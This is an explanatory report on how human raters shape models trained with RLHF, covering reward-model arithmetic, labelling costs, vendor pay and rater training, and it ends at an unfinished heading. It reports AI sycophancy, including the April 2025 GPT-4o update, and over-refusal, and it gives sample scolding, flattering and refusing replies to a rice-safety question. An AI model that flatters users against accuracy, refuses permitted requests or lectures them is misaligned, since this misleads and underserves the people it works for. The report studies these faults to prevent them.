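# Human raters in RLHF: costs, rating errors and the risk of abrasive models

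## How human ratings become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. The model first goes through pre-training, a much larger stage that teaches it to continue documents in whatever way its training text makes likely, and that text contains plenty of rudeness and error. To turn this model into an assistant, developers pay people to compare answers, train a second model to predict their choices, and adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The literature calls these people annotators, labellers or crowdworkers; this report calls them all raters.

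Raters' choices shape the tone of a model's answers as well as their content. Badly prepared raters might therefore reward the wrong tone and make the model scolding, curt or hostile. Judging this risk requires understanding how a click on "this answer is better" changes what the model writes.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present form, using video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. A program fitted a reward function to their choices while an agent learned to maximise it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and it is very unclear how to write a reward for that movement by hand. The researchers wanted a method for goals that people can recognise but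 not necessarily demonstrate. In some of their tasks, people also found it easier to compare two clips than to score one.

Nobody can write a formula that scores the quality of a reply and weighs accuracy, clarity and tact correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, gives this as the reason developers need preference data. It adds a practical reason, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

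### One question, two answers

Suppose a user left cooked rice on the counter overnight and asks whether reheating it until it steams will make it safe to eat. The question is naive, because bacteria in rice can leave a toxin that survives reheating. Answer A explains this, advises throwing the rice away, and mentions that leftovers should go into the fridge within an hour or two. Answer B gives the same helpful advice but first scolds the user, saying that any adult should know something so basic.

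*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The same sequence of steps is still standard.

The process starts with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote such answers, and tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For the rice question, a contractor would presumably write something like A. The resulting model mostly answers like an assistant, though it may still occasionally produce an answer like B.

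The developer next collects preference labels. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each preference label records which answer in a pair the rater ranked higher. Some interfaces also let the rater mark how much better that answer is, but developers often reduce this to a plain choice before training.

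The label doesn't record why the rater preferred one response. A rater may have picked A because B was insulting, because A was shorter, or because A came first on the screen. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) identifies this as how undesirable tendencies get into training unnoticed, because a reward model can reproduce them without anyone seeing what drives the scores. When OpenAI evaluated its models, raters filled in a form with a box for "Expresses moral judgment", but the reward model learned only from the comparisons.

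### From labels to a score

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects numbers to choices, and most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, converts the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

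If 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, solving σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.8 gives a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Training finds this gap by minimising a penalty for bad predictions. The penalty for each label is −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the answer the rater chose and r_l is the score of the other. The total penalty for the hundred labels is 69.3 at a gap of zero, falls to its minimum of 50.0 at a gap of 1.39, and rises to 64.9 at a gap of 3, where the model gives too low a probability to the twenty choices of B. Developers seldom put a hundred raters on one pair, so the reward model has to estimate such splits from many similar pairs with few labels each.

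If the 80 had preferred B, the same formula would give a gap of −1.39 and scolding would get the higher score, whether or not those raters were right.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding five points to both does not change it. A label can therefore only rank the answers shown against each other. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Similarly, if both answers scold equally, the choice between them provides no information about scolding.

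### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, without any human labels. Raters never see these answers, so the reward model's scores take the place of human ratings.

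Left alone, this process tends to run off into odd text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each answer the algorithm maximises

r(answer) − β · ln[π(answer) / π_start(answer)]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_start is the probability that the model gave it before this step, and β sets how much drift costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, list what the penalty is for: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, it preserves variety, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

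They also restate the known result that, at the optimum of this training, the odds of A against B in the tuned model equal the odds in the starting model multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the reward gap is 1.39, then with β = 1 the tuned model favours A by 4 to 1, the same as the raters' split. With β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are about a million to one. These values of β are only illustrations, and real training stops short of the optimum, but in general a weak penalty (a small β) turns a majority preference among raters into a much stronger preference in the model. Even if only 60% of raters preferred the scolding answer, β = 0.1 would produce odds of about 58 to 1 in its favour.

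Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO expresses the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities, puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the model to make chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

RLHF spread because it worked. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

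### Where human ratings stand in 2026

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls RLHF the dominant method for fine-tuning on human preferences, with DPO and related methods gaining ground. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also says most providers rely heavily on RLHF, and criticises how little they disclose.

Training now uses two other signals alongside human labels. One is AI feedback, in which a model supplies the labels or scores. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, so that training does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as substitutes for human ones, biased wherever the AI judge's probability of preferring an answer differs from people's. The other signal is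 an automatic check by a program, which can verify, for example, that a sum is right or that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g.

How developers mix the three is not public. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. A program that checks sums is little use for detecting condescension, so tone still depends largely on the judgment of a human rater or an AI judge.

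### What counts as abrasive

Abrasive behaviour means answers that needlessly scold, belittle, threaten or dismiss the user. People often confuse it with other faults and with one virtue, and the question about rice illustrates the differences.

| Behaviour | A reply to the question about rice |
|---|---|
| Abrasive behaviour | "Throw it out. How does a grown adult not know this?" |
| Over-refusal: declining a request that the developer's own policy says the model should answer | "I can't advise on whether food is safe to eat." |
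| Sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy | "Smart thinking! A good steaming will take care of it." |
| Justified disagreement | "No, reheating won't make it safe. Please throw it out." |

Over-refusal and abrasiveness often occur together, as when a model declines a request and lectures the user, but either can occur without the other. A refusal can be polite, and answer B in the example scolds the user while helping, so counting refusals doesn't measure abrasiveness. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, lists refusing reasonable requests separately from lecturing, condescension and preachy wording.

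The words "without need" exclude harshness that the user asks for or the situation requires. In its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, a request that generally overrides the default rule against abuse. In an emergency, a curt "call an ambulance now" is appropriate and should not be softened.

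Disagreement is harder to separate from rudeness, since a correction can sting however kindly the model words it. Developers still want models to correct users. When OpenAI announced a revision of the Spec, it included critical feedback among the things its models should offer, and The Decoder quotes the company's wish for a "firm sounding board" in place of "a sponge that doles out praise". Excessive praise is a real risk. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, against the company's own Spec. A developer who trains away everything that users dislike hearing would also lose useful answers, such as the one that keeps them from eating the rice.

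### The claim as a chain

The worry about scolding models is really four claims, and each has to hold for the next to matter:

1. Raters depart from what the developer wants.
2. The reward model learns the departure.
3. Training strengthens it.
4. Users are harmed.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) warn that without precise instructions to raters, safety data may make a model overly cautious or give it an undesirable style, "such as being judgmental". They describe this as a possible effect, and only for safety-related requests rather than conversation in general.

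The first link assumes that the raters' job is to apply the developer's standard. Coyne calls this the extension model. Raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule them freely. In his two alternatives, raters supply independent evidence or hold some authority of their own, so a rater who disagrees with the developer has not necessarily made a mistake. The claim about badly prepared raters makes most sense under the extension model.

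Raters may share the developer's priorities and still unintentionally reward something else. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated them. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. Raters are also usually not the people who asked the question, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two may understand a request differently. Raters may find it easier to overlook, or even approve of, a scolding aimed at a stranger than one aimed at themselves.

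On the second link, *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even the best reward models have biases, including a preference for the phrasing of particular model families. It traces many biases to developers' decisions, so a skewed reward model does not by itself prove that the raters were at fault. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the reward model favoured sycophancy even though its labels came not from human raters but from Gemma, an AI model working under a constitution that discourages sycophancy.

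The arithmetic of the KL penalty supports the third link, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that training can amplify raters' implicit biases. Because training multiplies odds that already exist, a preference for scolding has very little effect if the starting model almost never scolds.

The fourth link needs evidence beyond scores that users encounter the behaviour and are worse off for it, for instance because they stop asking questions or ignore sound advice. The early evidence, if anything, points the other way. OpenAI's raters found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3's, and moral judgments were too rare in answers to customers' prompts to show a statistically significant difference between the models. But most of these raters had also supplied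 the preferences used to train InstructGPT, so if they shared a habit of scolding, they would not have seen it as a fault.

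## What human feedback costs and why it is slow

To catch a mistake that a rater can't see, developers need another rater to judge the same pair, a reviewer who knows what the developer wants, or a new set of labels. They pay for this work by the hour and wait weeks for it, so the price of ratings affects how many mistakes stay in the data.

### A worked budget

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer wants preference labels on 100,000 pairs of answers, and that a rater paid $25 an hour needs 6 minutes to read the prompt and both answers and choose one. Each label then costs $2.50, and labelling every pair once takes 10,000 hours and costs $250,000.

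Developers can't measure whether raters agree if each pair gets only one label. Three labels per pair cost $750,000. If each rater independently picks the right answer 80% of the time, a majority of three picks it 89.6% of the time, so tripling the cost roughly halves the errors. Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that all three share. A developer who mainly wants to know how often two raters choose the same answer can put three raters on a tenth of the pairs and one on the rest, for $300,000.

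Checking the work adds another 3,000 hours and $120,000 if reviewers paid $40 an hour spend 6 minutes on each label in a 10% sample. Some pairs turn out to be useless, perhaps because the raters rushed or neither answer made sense. If the developer discards a fifth of the pairs, each remaining one costs a quarter more, since the same money buys 80,000 pairs instead of 100,000. Developers also often hire raters through a vendor, and if the vendor keeps a third of the fee, the developer pays one and a half times the cost of the labour.

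| Running budget (illustrative) | Total | Per usable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | $250,000 | $2.50 |
| Three labels per pair | $750,000 | $7.50 |
| Add checks on one label in ten | $870,000 | $8.70 |
| Discard a fifth of the pairs | $870,000 | $10.88 |
| Add the vendor's share | $1,305,000 | $16.31 |

In general,

price per usable comparison = (w · t · k + c) / [(1 − d)(1 − m)]

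where w is hourly pay, t the hours per label, k the number of labels per pair, c the cost of checking per pair, d the share of pairs discarded and m the vendor's share of the price. A developer who took one label per pair and skipped the checks would pay $4.69 per usable comparison instead of $16.31, assuming the same rate of discards. The saving is immediate, while any damage to the model appears only after training, if anyone notices it.

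Ranking several answers at once lowers the price of each comparison. If one of OpenAI's nine-answer rankings for InstructGPT took 45 minutes at $25 an hour, each of its 36 pairs would cost about 52 cents. But a reward model would learn less from these pairs than from 36 separate ones, because they all come from the same nine answers and reflect one person's taste.

Lambert gives the best public account of a real contract. His example of a smaller contract is about $500,000 over six weeks. At the prices in the table, that sum would buy 12,600 hours of work, or about 105 people working 20 hours a week, and yield around 31,000 usable comparisons. Lambert also thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that they never use in a final model, which the table doesn't include. If half of a developer's finished datasets went unused, the price of the data it did use would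 double again.

### What raters earn

Hourly pay varies far more than anything else in the formula. Most public figures concern Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade training material for AI developers. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, in Dagens PS, collects rates from Mercor's adverts and its summary of salary websites. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint gives further examples.

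| Work | Pay per hour | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's summary, in Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's summary, in Dagens PS |
| Video editor who captions and rates clips | up to $45 | Mint |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Mercor's adverts, in Dagens PS |
| Poet | up to $150 | Mint |
| Doctor | $110–250 | Mercor's adverts, in Dagens PS |

Mercor reports an average rate of $111 an hour. If every hourly rate in the worked budget rose in proportion and a comparison still took 6 minutes, each usable comparison would cost about $72.

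Qualifications explain only part of the spread in pay. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiled from adverts from November and early December 2026, compares roles open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at one vendor, Surge AI, and $24 at another, Volga Partners. A developer who buys "expert" data could therefore be buying very different labour depending on the vendor.

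Adverts also overstate some workers' pay. According to Dagens PS, the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company promising Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as €3. Recorded hours can understate the time people work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) contains a Chinese-language text of an investigation for which a Verge journalist interviewed more than 30 workers. One of them, a scriptwriter, turned off the time-tracking software while he read instructions and whenever he ran over the limit, because he feared losing the project. His employer's records would show the task as faster and cheaper than it was.

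### What the vendors take

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026). About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

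Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims a higher figure, an annualised $2 billion. The two figures are compatible because an annualised figure usually multiplies a recent month by twelve, so a fast-growing company can reach it well before its accounts show that much for a full year. An annualised $2 billion means about $167 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the first half.

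Both numbers are gross. Mercor's annualised revenue is everything its customers pay, including the money that goes to the experts, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained about an earlier figure. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* cites Bloomberg's report that contractors receive 60–70% of the amount billed. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's article, puts Mercor's gross margin at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The one-third share in the worked budget is based on those margins.

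Other vendors keep a larger share of what customers pay. Innodata, a listed data company with revenue of $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, has an adjusted gross margin of 47%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*. Innodata sells several kinds of data service, so its margin on ratings alone may differ. At that margin, the price in the worked budget would be $20.52 per usable comparison.

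The vendor's share covers expenses as well as profit. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its own employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

Mercor's rivals are growing too. Two people familiar with the finances of Handshake, a former student job site, told The Information that its AI-training business had reached nearly $1 billion in annualised gross revenue, up from $550 million in January. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS.

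These revenue figures don't measure spending on preference labels, because the same companies also sell expert-written tasks and evaluations of finished models, and they don't publish a breakdown. Estimates for the whole industry are even less precise. *Feeding the machine*, a Verge article from December 2025, cites rough guesses by investors and insiders that AI developers were spending over $10 billion a year on training data, with most of the money coming from about five companies, but it warns that no good statistics exist.

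### From choosing answers to writing criteria

Fortune (2024) named RLHF as a significant source of rising data costs, along with the hiring of doctors, lawyers and scientists to label technical material. Since then, developers have asked experts to write a task, an ideal answer and a checklist of what a good answer must contain, instead of choosing between two answers. Other people or an AI judge can then score new answers against the checklist, which the industry calls a rubric.

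The Verge reported that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run the code to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

A rubric takes much longer to produce than a preference label. The vendor AfterQuery claims in the announcement of its $30 million funding round that the expert data it describes takes a person 8 hours to generate. 科技迷M published an account of a retail specialist whose time allowance per task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, 8 hours of work costs $888 and 3.5 hours about $389. Adding discards and the vendor's share, as in the worked budget, would bring a developer's cost for the 8-hour task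 to $1,665, about a hundred times the cost of a usable comparison.

A rubric costs far more than a preference label, but it can score any number of answers to its task, while a label covers only one pair. If a model attempts the task a thousand times during training, the $1,665 rubric costs $1.67 per attempt, plus the cost of running the judge. However, the same budget covers fewer tasks with rubrics. The $1.3 million that bought 80,000 comparisons in the worked budget would buy fewer than 800 rubrics at this price.

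That trade makes more sense for accuracy in law or finance than for tone. A model can be condescending in any conversation, and a few hundred professional tasks cover very few of the situations where that might happen. A checklist for a merger analysis may well not mention tone. Vendors do still sell ratings of tone. One Mercor project asked contractors to judge whether a chatbot had spoken appropriately to users, many of whom appeared to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

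Expert tasks also go out of date. Developers often want only tasks that their current model fails, so a better model can make an expensive task worthless. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he devises problems he expects no model to solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT answer them within half an hour.

### Is human data more expensive than computing?

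Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that in 2024 the industry spent about 3.1 times as much on data labelling as on training compute. They compared the combined estimated revenue of large labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B.

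The data side of this ratio is much broader than the compute side. Vendor revenue covers a year of work for all the vendors' customers, including data for experiments and unreleased models. The compute side excludes all research before the final run and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang state these exclusions and call their compute figure marginal, but readers could easily mistake the ratio for a comparison of total budgets.

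They also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. The factor is not a reliable measure of how fast total spending grew. Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so an extra $99 million at Mercor cannot explain most of an 88-fold rise in a total that includes Scale. The factor probably averages the companies' separate growth rates.

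Zhu and Kang's two case studies show how much the comparison between data and compute costs depends on the price per item. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, cost about $500,000 in training compute and used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to label each sample, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the compute. At the worked budget's $16.31 per item, the ratio would be 4.6, and at $2.50 the data would cost less than the compute. The second case, SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, cost $360 to train, against an estimated $60,000 for 600 expert annotations. The $360 can only have paid for tuning an existing model. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more in both cases if their $100 price were ten times too high. That is true for the expert problems with checkable answers that they are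 pricing, but choosing between two replies is a much smaller job.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) reports a far larger ratio, but for a different cost. It estimates what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the training text of each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, this would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The estimate is of what developers would owe the writers of books, articles and code under the paper's proposal, almost none of whom received that money. It does not measure the price of hiring raters.

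Large developers, however, seem to spend much less on data than on training. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* says OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, and possibly $19 billion in 2026. If five companies split The Verge's $10 billion figure for data evenly, each would have spent about $2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's expected training bill for 2025. The real split is unknown, so this is only a rough guide.

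An older forecast gives an even smaller share. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI planned to spend $500 million in one year on acquiring training data, falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The same forecast put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $4 billion, but the actual figure was about $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The forecast is so too old to describe current spending on data. The Financial Times also put OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending at roughly $19 billion, which includes much more than computing.

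Human data can therefore cost more than a particular tuning run and still be a modest part of a large developer's budget. OpenAI could afford three raters per comparison many times over. Small teams have less choice, and Lambert notes that many of them use AI feedback or someone else's reward model instead of human data.

### Why collection takes weeks

Even developers with enough money face delays. They first have to find raters, which Lambert compares to getting scarce AI chips because vendors have limited capacity and give priority to large or famous customers. Foody claims that demand for Mercor's experts is three to four times what the company can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but Lambert, writing as a buyer, describes the same shortage and reports that developers must book mathematics and programming raters weeks in advance. A team that realises it should wait and collect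 the data on an improved model may be unable to move its booking.

Lambert describes data companies repeatedly delivering what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Events outside the contract can also interrupt the work. Meta suspended its projects with Mercor indefinitely after a security breach in March 2026, according to Outlook Business. Some of Scale AI's customers reportedly left in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company. A developer that changes vendors presumably has to teach the new raters its standards from the beginning.

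Before rating starts, the developer and the vendor agree on labelling instructions, which define what counts as a better answer. The instructions are long because they have to cover what raters should do when, for example, the more accurate answer is also the ruder one.

The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. In Lambert's six-week example, raters and the developer spend part of the first weeks on calibration, comparing judgments and adjusting until the ratings match the instructions. Developers expect to discard more data from these early batches than from later ones. They hope the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five, which leaves only a week or two when everything works as intended.

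This schedule works only if the developer can train on each batch as it arrives. A team without working training and evaluation software can't give the vendor useful corrections. Lambert describes first-time buyers who, in the last weeks of a contract, have to keep collecting labels for answers from a model they no longer trust.

### Labels that go out of date

Preference labels are most useful when they are on-policy, meaning that raters judged answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Different models produce different kinds of answers, and a reward model is most reliable on the kinds that raters compared in its training data.

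In the earlier example of the user who left rice on the counter, suppose the model almost never scolded anyone when raters compared its answers. Hardly any pair would contain a scolding answer, so the reward model would learn little about scolding. If a new version of the model started adding lectures about food safety months later, the reward model would still score them, but the score would be a guess based on other features, such as length or confidence. Finding out what people think of the lectures would require new ratings of the new model's answers.

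Developers deal with this by repeating the process. According to Lambert, Meta collected preference data for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, in 14 stages. The reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe repeated rounds of training, which he takes as a sign that fresh data helps, though he concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". He also cites research in which on-policy data worked better than popular public datasets that mix answers from many models.

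The example answers that people write for the first step of training stay useful longer because they don't depend on how the current model behaves. This is one reason Lambert describes buying them as less rushed.

Policy changes also add costs, because preference labels don't record raters' reasons. If a developer decides that the model should stop moralising, it can't search the old labels for raters who rewarded moralising, so someone has to reread the pairs. Suppose the change affects 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs in the worked budget. Relabelling those with three raters each would cost $37,500 in pay, and finding them, at one minute for every pair in the dataset, would cost about $41,700. Software can narrow the search, but it may miss the subtler cases. OpenAI once had to repair a safety dataset after raters had worked from unclear instructions.

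Faults that appear only in the trained model take the longest to correct. A single condescending answer that a rater preferred looks like one person's odd choice. The pattern becomes obvious once the reward model has learned it and training has strengthened it. Suppose a six-week contract delivers labels in weekly batches, and training and testing on each batch takes two weeks. The developer would discover a fault from the first batch at the end of week three, when the second and third batches had already arrived. Corrected instructions could reach raters in week four at the earliest, and by then they would have spent half the contract labeling under the faulty instructions.

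## How raters are chosen, instructed and trained

Corrected instructions help only if raters understand them and have time to apply them. People who blame bad ratings on poor training may mean that the developer hired unsuitable raters, gave them unclear labelling instructions, skipped calibration, or left them too little time.

A rater might prefer answer B to the question about rice, the one that scolds the user, for several reasons. She may not notice condescension, or she may have followed an instruction to reward strong safety warnings. She may have misapplied a sensible instruction because nobody went through examples with her. Or she may have had only ninety seconds and picked the answer with the most emphatic warning. The label is the same in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, more practice won't help a rater who has correctly understood a bad instruction.

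### Selection

Raters should be selected by testing the judgment the job requires, and OpenAI came fairly close to this with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag sensitive passages, which included judgemental writing as well as toxic, sexual, violent and political text, and to rank model answers. They then compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these replies out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average writing score of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

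Anthropic screened raters much more lightly for an early assistant, described in Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers recruited most raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They closely reviewed only the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgment. They did not filter raters by how often their ratings matched anyone else's.

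With 20 people supplying four-fifths of the labels, each supplies 4% on average, so one person's fondness for stern answers could affect the dataset. OpenAI tested how much such personal tastes matter by splitting its raters into five groups, training reward models on four of them and testing the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The small drop suggests that the raters mostly shared their preferences. The test can't detect a preference that the whole team had, such as one favoured by the screening.

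*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort, a public dataset of 40,476 rated pairs from the chip maker NVIDIA. The vendors Scale AI and Translated supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three ratings of each pair went into the final dataset, or about 19 per rater on average, so no single rater's taste has much influence. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. The requirements were less strict for the general category, which would include the question about rice. A physics degree helps a rater spot a faulty derivation, but it is no evidence that she will notice a condescending answer.

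### Labelling instructions

For its final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Raters could put helpfulness first if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Harmlessness included treating people with kindness and respect, so a rater who followed these instructions would reject answer B, which gives the same advice as answer A but less kindly.

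When OpenAI collected its training labels, however, raters put helpfulness first instead of following this order of priorities. The instructions also changed during the project, as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure and fixed confusing passages. Early on, OpenAI asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how someone would use the text. Careful recruitment would not have solved this problem, because the raters lacked the information to answer.

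Anthropic deliberately gave raters less guidance. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training methods, not to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let raters decide. They hoped that varied judgments from many people would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. In one task, raters asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In another, they tried to provoke harmful replies, including toxic language, and chose the more harmful of the two.

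Raters can interpret words like "helpful" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. A rater who only wants information has no reason to prefer answer A to answer B, while one who values support does. Neither has broken Anthropic's instructions, nor has a rater who favors a scolding because they think it will teach careless people to store rice properly.

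Raters may not follow instructions even when they are clearly worded. Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies containing broken web links, which they could have checked in a few seconds by clicking. Bai and colleagues had not expected raters to do much fact-checking.

DeepMind tried to remove some of the ambiguity by dividing good behaviour into specific rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe the 23 rules they wrote for Sparrow, a chatbot that searches the web for evidence. One rule is "Do not make statements which are threatening." The researchers drew on existing definitions of harmful language and microaggressions, and kept each rule short enough to understand on its own. A rater saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and recorded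 whether it had. Researchers could see from this record exactly what the rater objected to, which they could not see from a preference label.

In a separate task, Sparrow's raters picked the best of several replies. When the researchers trained Sparrow on these choices alone, people liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often when raters tried to make it. Adding the rule judgments to training reduced the violations. A developer who asks raters only which answer is best can therefore get a model that people like more but that behaves worse by the developer's own standard. Rules also have gaps, and Glaese and colleagues warn that theirs would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

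NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 are far more detailed than Anthropic's, but they mostly cover qualities other than tone. Raters scored each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They could tick a box for an unwarranted refusal or for failing to correct a false premise, but not for condescension or rudeness. They could still mark a rude answer down in their overall judgment. NVIDIA also removed profanity and other potentially unsafe material before rating began, and raters skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model can therefore learn little from the dataset about open abuse, or about how to speak to a worried patient.

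### Calibration

Raters can read the same instructions and apply them differently, so developers add practice and feedback. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained raters on the project before they started and answered their questions in a shared chat room. DeepMind's raters completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks. For the first HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA required raters to take a course and pass preliminary assignments. Anthropic kept in touch with its regular raters through Slack and email, but mainly about pay and technical problems, since it had no detailed standard to teach.

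Calibration can also teach raters habits that the developer didn't intend. In HelpSteer3, raters from Scale AI usually said that one answer was "better", while raters from Translated more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts. Another possible explanation they give is that Translated's raters had easier prompts, which produced answers of more similar quality. If Scale AI's training did cause the difference, such training could presumably also affect which tone raters favour.

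### What agreement rates measure

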